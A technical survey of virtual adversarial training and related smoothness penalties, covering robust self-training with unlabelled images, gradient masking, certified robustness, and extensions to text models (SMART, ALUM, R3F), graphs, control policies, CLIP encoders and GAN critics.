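Fixed targets look risky because the network that supplies them has seen only a few thousand labels. To measure the risk, Uesato and colleagues trained the labelling network on between 500 and 20,000 images, with error rates falling from 48% to 7%. In a separate series of experiments, they replaced correct labels with random wrong ones. The robust network then trained on 4,000 labelled and 16,000 pseudo-labelled images.

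Robust accuracy hardly changed as the labelling network's error rose from 7% to 23%. Even at 48% error, robust accuracy was 6.3 points higher than the best result without unlabelled images, and with random errors in half the labels it was 8.0 points higher. Ordinary training was much more sensitive to the labelling network's mistakes, losing about 0.78 points of accuracy for each additional point of label error.

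Training on a wrong pseudo-label can still make a network more stable. If a photograph of a cat has the pseudo-label "dog", adversarial training trains the network to output "dog" at every point within the radius. The network learns the wrong label, but it also learns that small changes to the pixels should not alter its output, and this stability can carry over to other photographs. Uesato and colleagues give essentially this explanation, which fits the fact that most of the robust error comes from instability.

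A simple mathematical model supports the idea that robustness is harder to learn than ordinary accuracy. Two classes, labeled +1 and −1, follow normal distributions in d dimensions with means μ and −μ. The learner multiplies each input by its label and averages the results to get the weights of a linear classifier. A rough estimate of μ is enough for ordinary accuracy, but robustness under the L∞ norm requires a much better one because an attacker can exploit small errors in all d coordinates at once.

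Suppose the pseudo-labels are right two thirds of the time, independently of the noise in the inputs. The average is then μ/3 plus noise. Dividing the weights by three doesn't change any predictions. The noise shrinks as the number of inputs grows, so enough unlabelled inputs make up for the mistakes. In practice the mistakes depend on the inputs, which makes the proof harder. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, prove that the multiplier on μ is still at least 1/6 with high probability.

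In their theorem, the number of unlabelled inputs required grows at the same rate as the number of labelled inputs required for supervised learning, but the proven constant is 72 times as large. If half of the unlabelled inputs are pure noise instead of examples from the two classes, the number required quadruples.

### Robust self-training

Carmon and colleagues independently reached similar results with a method called robust self-training. An ordinary network with 96.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 pseudo-labels 500,000 additional images. A second network then trains with the TRADES loss on those images and the 50,000 labelled ones. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, under a PGD attack that Carmon's group tuned against their own model.

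| Training | Extra images | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-training | 500,000 | 96.4% | 0% |
| TRADES | None | 84.9% | 55.4% |
| TRADES with adapted VAT | 500,000 | 83.2% | 56.5% |
| Robust self-training | 500,000 | 89.7% | 62.5% |

The first row shows that more data does not produce robustness without adversarial training. The methods in the last two rows use the same images and the same ten-step search, but adapted VAT applies only the smoothness loss to the extra images, while robust self-training also applies cross-entropy with a fixed pseudo-label. That addition accounts for the six-point difference.

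The smoothness loss alone thus gained little from half a million images. Carmon and colleagues suggest two reasons. The pseudo-labels were very accurate, so they gave the network good direct information. And a network in robust training never becomes very accurate on clean images, so its own outputs are poorer targets.

They also added entropy minimisation, which had helped VAT in semi-supervised learning. In a smaller network, it reduced robust accuracy from 53.6% without the entropy term to 43.4% at a weight of 0.6 and 15.4% at a weight of 3, and standard accuracy fell to 19.1%. The network may have been starting to put every image confidently in one class, which neither the entropy term nor the smoothness loss prevents.

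Unlike Uesato and colleagues, they found that holding the clean output fixed made no difference to adapted VAT. They had 50,000 labels instead of 4,000, which may have been enough to stop the outputs from becoming uniform.

SVHN includes 531,000 extra labelled images, which makes it possible to measure directly what the labels add. Adding the images with pseudo-labels raised robust accuracy from 75.3% to 86.0%, and using their true labels instead raised it only slightly further, to 86.4%.

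### How unlabelled were the images?

For CIFAR-10, both groups took their extra images from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection gathered through web searches. CIFAR-10 is a labelled subset of this collection, so the extra images matched it unusually well. Uesato and colleagues kept only images from searches for the ten class names and related words, then ranked them with a classifier trained on CIFAR-10. Carmon and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise the ten classes and an eleventh class for everything else.

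People had not checked the 500,000 extra images individually, but a classifier trained on the full labelled set had chosen them. Carmon and colleagues report that these images and 8,000 labels were enough to beat supervised training with all 50,000 labels. Because of how the images were chosen, that result also relied indirectly on the full set of labels.

A model is less robust when its unlabelled training images are selected less carefully. Uesato and colleagues got a robust accuracy of 54.1% with 32,000 unlabelled images from CIFAR-10, but 48.6% with the same number from the web collection. They also had to remove near-copies of the test images. Robust accuracies were 0.5 to 2 points higher in an earlier version of their experiments, which removed only exact copies.

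### Robustness to VAT's own perturbation

All these figures come from multi-step attacks. The 2017 paper on VAT used a much weaker test. Miyato and colleagues trained one network on CIFAR-10 with VAT and another without it, computed virtual adversarial perturbations for each, and tested both networks on both sets of altered images. At perturbation lengths around 1, where the changes were plainly visible but the objects were still recognisable, the VAT-trained network made far fewer mistakes on both sets.

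With longer perturbations, however, the VAT-trained network changed its answers, while the other network more often kept its original label for images that were no longer recognisable. Miyato and colleagues regard changing the answer as more natural.

The test shows that VAT smooths the model's outputs as intended, including on new images and under perturbations generated with another network. Robustness to an attacker who searches harder remains untested. The method used here finds the direction in which the output is most sensitive to very small steps, and that direction may point towards the correct answer. One of the two networks had also trained against these perturbations. The perturbation lengths were measured on whitened images, so they can't be converted into a radius such as 8/255.

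### Masked gradients

Training against a weak attack can teach a network to defeat that attack without becoming robust. Suppose the correct class leads by 2 logits at the clean image, trails by 1 halfway along the attack direction, and leads by 2 again at the full radius ε. A single step of length ε lands where the prediction is correct, so it misses the misclassification halfway. VAT always scales its perturbation to the full length, so it can miss the same misclassification during training.

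This is a form of gradient masking, in which a network's gradients no longer lead attackers to adversarial examples, even though those examples still exist. Extreme confidence can also cause it. Multiplying all the logits by 100 changes no predictions, so robust accuracy stays the same. But the probabilities around most images become so close to 0 or 1 that their gradients round to zero. The smoothness loss also falls at images far enough from the decision boundary, as it does in logistic regression.

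The effect has misled researchers before. Zhang and colleagues list five published defences for CIFAR-10 that relied on masked gradients. The defences had robust accuracy between 0% and 15% under attacks designed to get around the masking.

Comparing direct attacks with attacks computed on another network can reveal masking. The direct attack has more information and should do more damage, unless the gradients it relies on are misleading. A TRADES network with β = 1 passes this check. Its robust accuracy was 87.60% against perturbations from an ordinary network, 70.14% against perturbations from an adversarially trained one, and 49.14% against a direct attack. Increasing the direct attack from 20 steps to 1,000 lowered accuracy only to 48.90%.

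### What stronger attacks found

Running the same attack for more steps still missed some adversarial examples. Uesato and colleagues also used an attack called MultiTargeted, which targets each wrong class in turn, with 200 steps and 20 random starts per class. An attack that only moves the input away from the correct class follows whichever wrong class looks most promising at each step, and it can get stuck when targeting another class would have worked.

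The networks in the next table trained on all of CIFAR-10. The last three also used images from the web collection. Depth is the number of layers.

| Training | Depth | Extra images | 20-step attack | MultiTargeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-based PGD | 34 | None | 52.93% | 47.10% |
| TRADES | 34 | None | 57.11% | 52.58% |
| Online and fixed targets | 34 | 200,000 | 62.18% | 53.35% |
| Online and fixed targets | 34 | 500,000 | 58.04% | 48.99% |
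| Online and fixed targets | 106 | 200,000 | 63.65% | 56.30% |

With 34 layers, the 200,000 extra images improved on TRADES by 5.07 points under the 20-step attack but by only 0.77 points under the stronger MultiTargeted attack. The larger gain of 3.72 points came with both the extra images and a network three times as deep. The table has no TRADES network of that depth trained without extra images, so it is unclear how much of that gain came from the data.

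The advantage of TRADES over label-based PGD holds up better. It is 4.2 points under the weaker attack and 5.5 under the stronger one.

Uesato and colleagues tested their best network for gradient masking in several ways. A strong PGD attack lowered robust accuracy to 61.1%, while an attack that estimates gradients from the outputs alone lowered it only to 64.9%. On randomly chosen images, PGD reached nearly the same loss from every random start. But MultiTargeted lowered robust accuracy by almost five points more than PGD, and on some of the images where only MultiTargeted succeeded, PGD's result depended on where it started. They take this as evidence of masking on individual images. All these robust accuracies are upper limits, because a better attack could lower them.

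### Guarantees without an attack

A certificate avoids this uncertainty by proving that no perturbation within a radius can change the prediction. Carmon and colleagues obtained certificates using random noise, which had given almost no robustness in the earlier comparison. They trained a network to keep its output distribution stable when they added Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.25 to each pixel value. To classify an image, they ran the network on many noisy copies and took the most common answer. A wider margin in this vote gives a larger radius within which the answer provably cannot change.

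At an L∞ radius of 2/255, they certified correct predictions for 63.8% of CIFAR-10 test images with the 500,000 extra images and for 58.6% without them. Unlabelled data therefore improved robustness that doesn't depend on the choice of attack. The radius is a quarter of the usual 8/255, and standard accuracy was 80.7%, nine points lower than with adversarial training on the same images. Adapted VAT also improved the certificates, but much less than self-training did.

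### Many classes

The KL divergence counts every change in the output distribution, including changes among classes that have no chance of being predicted. With many classes, these changes can add up. The divergence splits exactly into two parts. If class A has the highest probability before the perturbation, then

$$\mathrm{KL} = \mathrm{KL}(\text{A against the rest}) + (1-p_A)\,\mathrm{KL}(\text{within the rest}).$$

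Suppose a model with 1,000 classes gives the top class a probability of 0.5 and spreads the other half evenly. One perturbation keeps the top class at 0.5, makes about half of the other classes ten times less likely, and moves the lost probability to the remaining ones. Its divergence is 0.415, whereas making another class as likely as the top class can produce a divergence as low as 0.343. Maximising the divergence would select the first perturbation over this one, even though the first leaves the prediction unchanged, and training would then focus on smoothing the outputs for improbable classes.

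The factor 1 − p_A limits the problem when the model is confident. If the top class has a probability of 0.99, the same rearrangement produces a divergence of only 0.008. The objection therefore applies mainly to uncertain predictions, which large radii tend to produce. Attacking the predicted label, as Uesato and colleagues do, focuses the search on changing the prediction, although their training loss still includes the improbable classes.

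TRADES has worked with more than ten classes. It won the defence track of a 2018 competition on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, ahead of about 2,000 submissions. On average, attackers needed perturbations 11.41% larger to fool it than to fool the runner-up. However, they could see only its predicted labels. The competition also didn't compare the KL divergence with another loss in the same network, so the result doesn't establish how much the improbable classes matter.

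### TRADES in a recent comparison

TRADES remains a common baseline. Wei and colleagues used it as one in 2026, and it again did better than label-based PGD on CIFAR-10. Their robust accuracies aren't comparable with the 2019 figures because they used an L2 radius of 0.5, while the L∞ radius of 8/255 used in 2019 allows changes with an L2 length of up to 1.74.

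## Can the method be used beyond image classifiers?

The method works for any model whose input can be changed by small amounts, if the resulting change in its output can be measured. Researchers have applied it to text, graphs, control policies and models that give no class probabilities. Its benefit is clearest in text classification with unlabelled data. For fine-tuning language models, random noise often works about as well.

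| Setting | What the perturbation changes | What the method compares |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | Word embeddings | Class probabilities |
| Graph network | Features of the nodes | Class probabilities of each node |
| Control policy | The agent's observation | Action probabilities |
| Image encoder | Pixels | Embeddings |
| Critic of an image generator | Pixels | A single score |

### Text classification

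Words can't be changed by small amounts the way pixels can, but neural networks first convert each word into a list of numbers, called its embedding, which can be. In their 2016 paper on text, Miyato and colleagues join the embeddings of all the words in a text into one long vector, then use one power iteration to find the perturbation of total length ε that most alters the class probabilities.

The embeddings need a fixed scale. Otherwise the network could make them ten times larger and the next layer's weights ten times smaller, which would leave its predictions unchanged but make the same perturbation a tenth as effective. Miyato and colleagues therefore normalise the embedding v_k of each word:

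$$\bar v_k = \frac{v_k - \mathrm{E}(v)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(v)}}$$

The mean and variance are taken over the vocabulary, with each word weighted by its frequency in the training texts.

The perturbed word embeddings don't correspond to any real sentence. On the IMDB film reviews, each embedding has 256 coordinates, so after normalisation two random words are typically about 23 apart. A radius of 5, which worked well, limits the total perturbation across a review. In a review of average length (239 words), each word therefore moves by only about 0.3, far too little to reach another word. Someone who can only type words cannot carry out this attack, and Miyato and colleagues present the training as regularisation, not as a defence.

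The classifier was an LSTM, a network that reads text one word at a time. It was first trained to predict the next word in labelled and unlabelled text. Elec contains reviews of electronic products. DBpedia contains Wikipedia pages, all of them labelled. The table shows test error.

| Training | IMDB | Elec | Reuters | Rotten Tomatoes | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 7.39% | 6.24% | 7.40% | 17.9% | 0.90% |
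| Label-based perturbations | 6.21% | 5.61% | 7.12% | 16.8% | 0.79% |
| VAT | 5.91% | 5.54% | 7.05% | 19.1% | 0.76% |
| Both | 6.09% | 5.40% | 6.97% | 16.6% | – |

VAT beat the baseline on four of the five datasets. On IMDB, random perturbations of labelled and unlabelled reviews gave an error of 6.78%, so the choice of direction accounted for more than half of VAT's gain. *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text* (2018) repeated the comparison with new code and reported errors of 5.69% for VAT and 6.44% for random perturbations. Its own version, which moves embeddings only towards other words, had an error of 5.66%, so this restriction did not reduce accuracy.

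VAT also changed what the embeddings represent. In the baseline, "bad" was the third nearest neighbour of "good", probably because the two words fit the same places in a sentence. After VAT, it was the 21st.

The method failed on Rotten Tomatoes, a set of short film review snippets, when trained with 9,596 labelled snippets and 7.9 million unlabelled Amazon reviews. Each training step used 64 labelled snippets and 512 unlabelled reviews, and Miyato and colleagues suggest that this imbalance let the smoothness loss overwhelm the labelled loss. Adding label-based perturbations removed the problem, which fits this explanation.

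### SMART and ALUM

Most language models are now pre-trained on a large body of text and then fine-tuned for a task, often with few labelled examples. *SMART* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2019) adds two penalties to fine-tuning to reduce overfitting. The first is VAT's smoothness loss on the embeddings, with the KL divergence summed over both orders of its arguments. The second limits how far the model's outputs move from those of its recent versions.

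They tested each part by removing it from a fine-tuned BERT, an early pre-trained language model. In MNLI and RTE, the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, but MNLI has 393,000 training examples and RTE has 2,500. In QNLI, it must decide whether a sentence answers a question.

| Version | MNLI | RTE | QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 84.5% | 63.5% | 91.1% |
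| SMART | 85.6% | 71.2% | 91.7% |
| SMART without the smoothness loss | 84.8% | 70.8% | 91.3% |
| SMART without the limit on movement | 85.4% | 71.2% | 91.6% |

On MNLI, most of the gain depended on the smoothness loss. On RTE, the total gain was much larger, but either penalty alone produced nearly all of it. The benefit also varies with the task. *BERTer* (2024) applied SMART's smoothness loss to three tasks, and accuracy rose on only one, paraphrase detection.

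*Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) introduced ALUM, which adds the smoothness loss to pre-training. BERT learns by predicting hidden words. If the hidden word in "the ___ was delicious" is "soup", then "bread" would also have been a good answer, so the label is partly arbitrary. A label-based perturbation treats "soup" as the only right answer, whereas VAT only penalizes changes in the prediction. Liu and colleagues found VAT better for this reason, and pre-training benefited from giving the smoothness loss ten times the weight they used in fine-tuning.

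An ALUM step takes longer than an ordinary one, so the researchers also trained a standard BERT for enough extra steps to match ALUM's training time. On SQuAD v1.1, a reading comprehension test, the F1 score was 88.5 for the standard model, 89.6 with the extra steps and 90.8 with ALUM. Accuracy on MNLI was 84.5%, 85.0% and 85.8%, respectively. Extra training time alone therefore doesn't explain ALUM's gains, but these comparisons include no model pre-trained with random noise.

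### Does random noise do just as well?

Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2020), in *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse*, argued that the search for a worst direction is unnecessary. Their method, R3F, keeps SMART's two-way KL divergence but adds random noise z to the embeddings:

$$\text{loss} = \text{ordinary loss} + \lambda\big[\mathrm{KL}(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+z)) + \mathrm{KL}(p(x+z)\,\|\,p(x))\big].$$

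By their count, SMART with one search step doubles the computation of ordinary fine-tuning, and R3F increases it by a third. They compared the methods on seven tasks with RoBERTa-Large, a stronger successor of BERT. The ordinary fine-tuning runs in the table use a longer, improved recipe. CoLA's score is a correlation, and the others are accuracies in per cent.

| Task | Ordinary, best run | SMART, best run | R3F, best run | SMART, median | R3F, median |
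|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 91.0 | 91.1 | 91.1 | 90.9 | 91.1 |
| QQP | 92.2 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 91.7 | 92.1 |
| RTE | 87.4 | 92.0 | 88.5 | 89.5 | 88.4 |
| QNLI | 94.8 | 95.6 | 95.3 | 94.8 | 95.1 |
| MRPC | 91.1 | 89.2 | 91.6 | 83.9 | 91.2 |
| CoLA | 69.4 | 70.6 | 71.2 | 69.4 | 70.6 |
| SST-2 | 96.9 | 96.9 | 97.0 | 96.6 | 96.2 |

R3F's best runs beat SMART's on three tasks, trail on two and tie on two. Its medians are higher on five of the seven. SMART's best-run figures come from Jiang and colleagues' paper, while its medians come from Aghajanyan and colleagues' runs. SMART's median on MRPC is 5.3 points below its published score, so the rerun may have used poor settings. The two largest gaps between best runs are on RTE and MRPC, which have very small test sets (277 and 408 sentence pairs), so each gap amounts to about ten pairs. The table supports the claim that noise can replace the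 search and take less compute, but not that it gives better results.

The input Fisher matrix H helps explain why the two methods are so close. Like RPT, R3F penalises the sum of H's eigenvalues. Six of these tasks have two classes and therefore only one sensitive direction. For small perturbations, noise with standard deviation σ in each coordinate then produces the same average KL divergence as VAT's perturbation with an L2 radius of σ. SMART's penalty differs because it uses the L∞ norm, but it also depends on that single direction.

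This also reconciles R3F with the IMDB result. Miyato and colleagues scaled their noise to the length of the adversarial perturbation, which makes the penalty much weaker than VAT's. Even if they used the full radius at every word, the average divergence would be 256 times smaller than VAT's under the quadratic approximation. R3F can use larger noise or a larger weight.

The adversarial methods may also use perturbations that are close to random noise. ALUM starts from random noise δ and adds 0.001 times the gradient of the divergence. That gradient is roughly Hδ, so the step hardly changes the noise unless H has eigenvalues in the hundreds. VAT and SMART rescale the gradient first, but Liu and colleagues' printed algorithm for ALUM does not. If their software followed the printed algorithm exactly, ALUM's gains could be as much evidence for training with random noise as for training with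 adversarial perturbations.

Dropout could blur the difference further if it switches off different units in the clean and perturbed passes. SMART's radius is 0.00001 per coordinate, so a perturbation that moves all 393,216 embedding coordinates of a 512-token text by that much has a total length of only about 0.006. The penalty could then mainly train the model to be consistent under dropout, regardless of the perturbation's direction.

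Later work has not settled the question. In *Improving Pre-trained Language Model Fine-tuning with Noise Stability Regularization*, Hua, Li and colleagues (2022) use random noise and report better results than SMART, but their method also differs from SMART by comparing hidden layers rather than only the output. *Representation Projection Invariance Mitigates Representation Collapse* (2022) accepts that R3F outperforms SMART and leaves SMART out of its baselines, so it provides no new test.

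Noise did worse when the goal was robustness. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) fine-tuned adversarially trained models against new kinds of attack and measured the share of inputs they classified correctly under every attack. Adversarial regularisation raised this share by up to about 7%, while random noise lowered it for many pairs of attacks. Noise could still help in the initial training phase. The two sets of results are compatible, because a method can improve ordinary accuracy without finding the directions an attacker would use.

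### Robustness to changed words

Stability around an embedding does not guarantee stability when an attacker replaces a word, because the replacement's embedding is usually much further away than a perturbation of 0.00001 per coordinate. Liu and colleagues cite an attack on a BERT classifier of Yelp reviews that reduced its accuracy from 95.6% to 6.8%.

Smoothing can still help with difficult text. When trained only on ANLI, a set of questions that people wrote to fool earlier models, RoBERTa scored 51.9% on the ANLI test set with ordinary fine-tuning and 56.9% with SMART. The questions were not written to fool the SMART model itself, so the result measures performance on hard examples more than resistance to an adaptive attacker.

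More recent methods adapt the perturbation to the structure of text. *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025) uses TAVAT as one of its baselines. TAVAT perturbs each token (a word or part of a word) separately instead of using one rigid ball around the whole sequence. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) still lists VAT among training methods for robustness. It describes regularisation as usually requiring less computation than adversarial training but sometimes being less effective against targeted attacks.

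### Models that produce text

A translation system or chatbot produces a sequence of tokens, with a separate probability distribution for each. If P and Q are the distributions over whole texts before and after the perturbation, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \mathbb{E}_{P}\Big[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}(P_t\,\|\,Q_t)\Big],$$

where P_t and Q_t are the distributions for token t, given the tokens before it in a text drawn from P. An average divergence of 0.01 per token adds up to 2 over 200 tokens. A small penalty per token can therefore hide a large change in the whole text.

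*Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR* (2026) uses a per-token penalty of this kind to keep a model's outputs similar for a prompt and an altered version of it, with the altered prompt's distribution as the penalty's first argument. The equality requires averaging over texts the model itself generates. Fixed texts are easier to use but give an approximation. The paper leaves open whether reducing the per-token penalty also makes the final answers more consistent, which is what users would care about.

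In speech translation, *Cross-Modal Robustness Transfer (CMRT)* (2026) mixes adversarial examples into the input and penalises the KL divergence between the resulting outputs and those for the clean speech and text. As the weight of this penalty increased from 1 to 10, translations of adversarial speech improved until the weight reached about 8, but translations of ordinary speech got worse, just as the smoothness loss in TRADES reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs.

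### Graphs

A graph network predicts a node's class from the node's own features and those of its neighbours. Each node might be a scientific paper, for example, with citations as links and word counts as features. The label-free perturbation changes the features to maximise the KL divergence between the class probabilities before and after the change. It suits this problem because researchers often know the features of every node but have labels for only a few.

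The method is harder to apply to graphs because perturbing one node also affects its neighbours' predictions. Suppose four linked nodes each base their prediction on the average of all four feature vectors. If all four vectors move by ε in the same direction, the average moves by ε, but if two of them move the opposite way, the average stays the same. This can happen when an algorithm computes the four perturbations separately, because power iteration can return either sign of the worst direction.

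*Batch Virtual Adversarial Training for Graph Convolutional Networks* (Deng, Dong and Zhu, 2019) proposes two solutions. One perturbs only nodes far enough apart that their neighbourhoods don't overlap, and the other optimises the perturbations of all nodes together. Both improved classification on standard citation graphs compared with ordinary training. Neither protects against an attacker who adds or removes links, because the perturbations don't change the graph's structure.

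### Control policies

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards which actions to take. Its policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action a in state s. There is usually no label for the correct action, since the reward may arrive much later. A label-free perturbation avoids this problem by changing what the agent observes so as to maximise

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid s+r)\big).$$

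The attack changes the agent's observation but not the true state. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) use this attack in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* and train policies to resist such changes. A robot's policy is often a normal distribution over movements, with a fixed variance σ². The divergence is then the squared change in the mean movement divided by 2σ², as in linear regression.

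Their training helped agents keep more of their reward under attack. They also prove that the loss of reward is at most a constant times the largest total variation distance between the two action distributions in any state. This constant can be very large. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, a standard argument gives 10,000. The total discounted reward cannot exceed 100, so the bound is informative only when the distance is below 0.01. Pinsker's inequality ensures this if the KL divergence is below 0.0002.

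The KL divergence also does not measure the consequences of actions. Steering left instead of right around a tree is a large change in the policy but may do no harm, while a slight change near a cliff can be disastrous. Attacks that also estimate future reward can therefore do more damage while changing the observation by the same amount.

### Embeddings instead of probabilities

Some models, such as encoders that turn images into embeddings for other systems to use, have no fixed set of classes. Contrastive learning trains an image encoder without labels, using a loss that falls as the embeddings of two altered versions of one image move closer together and those of different images move apart. In *Adversarial Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*, Kim, Tack and Hwang (2020) choose the perturbation that most increases this loss, so that the encoder confuses the image with others. Similarities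 between embeddings can also serve as probabilities, as in Zhao and colleagues' radio experiments. The KL divergence then still applies, but the probabilities depend on which other examples are in the comparison.

A simpler choice is to measure how far the embedding moves. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) do this in *Robust CLIP*. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, and classifies an image by finding the caption with the most similar embedding. Their method, FARE, fine-tunes the image encoder f by minimising

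$$\max_{\|r\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\|f(x+r)-f_0(x)\|_2^2,$$

where f₀ is the original encoder, which stays fixed. The fixed target prevents the encoder from giving every image the same embedding. It also keeps the new embeddings compatible with the text encoder and with language models that already use CLIP.

FARE needs no labels or captions, and its protection can extend to tasks chosen later. If a perturbation moves the normalized image embedding by a distance δ, the gap between its similarities to captions a and b changes by at most δ‖t_a − t_b‖, where t_a and t_b are the caption embeddings. Caption embeddings with a cosine similarity of 0.8 are 0.63 apart, so a movement below 0.079 cannot reverse a gap of 0.05. The embedding distance also remains useful when a classifier is so confident that perturbations barely change its probabilities.

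The drawback is that the distance includes changes that may not matter for any task. For example, a two-class model might use only the first of two embedding coordinates, with a logit gap of four times that coordinate. Moving from (0.25, 0) to (0.25, 1) gives a squared distance of 1 but a KL divergence of zero. Moving from the same point to (−0.25, 0) changes the prediction and gives a divergence of 0.46, but the squared distance is only 0.25. Maximizing the embedding distance would therefore favor the harmless move. The distance also depends on the embedding's scale, which is as arbitrary here as it is for word embeddings.

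Schlarmann and colleagues compared FARE with TeCoA, which fine-tunes CLIP on ImageNet using label-based perturbations. FARE preserved more of CLIP's ordinary performance on other tasks. It also improved the robustness of language models that take images as input, without retraining them. TeCoA was more robust on ImageNet, whose labels it had used in training.

### The critic of an image generator

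A generative adversarial network trains a generator to produce images and a second network to evaluate them. In the Wasserstein version, the second network is a critic that gives each image a single score. The critic must be 1-Lipschitz, which means its score cannot change faster than the image does.

Terjék looks for the perturbation that most violates this condition by maximising

$$\frac{|f(x+r)-f(x)|}{\|r\|_2},$$

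and penalises the critic when the ratio exceeds 1. Unlike VAT, this penalty allows some change in the output. Because the output is a single number, there is only one sensitive direction to second order, so one power iteration is a natural choice. Terjék also draws the length of the perturbation at random, between 0.1 and 10 on CIFAR-10, to test the critic at different scales.

Earlier researchers had penalised the same ratio for randomly chosen pairs of images, which worked poorly on CIFAR-10. With adversarial pairs, Terjék reached an average FID of 12.96. FID measures the difference between generated and real images, and lower is better. In his own code, a method that penalises the critic's gradient reached 15.42 at best by the end of training. On CelebA-HQ, a set of face photographs at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, the adversarial penalty did worse than the usual gradient penalty, with a best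 FID of 14.65 against 8.69. Terjék suggests that the settings favoured the gradient penalty because the original developers had tuned them for it.
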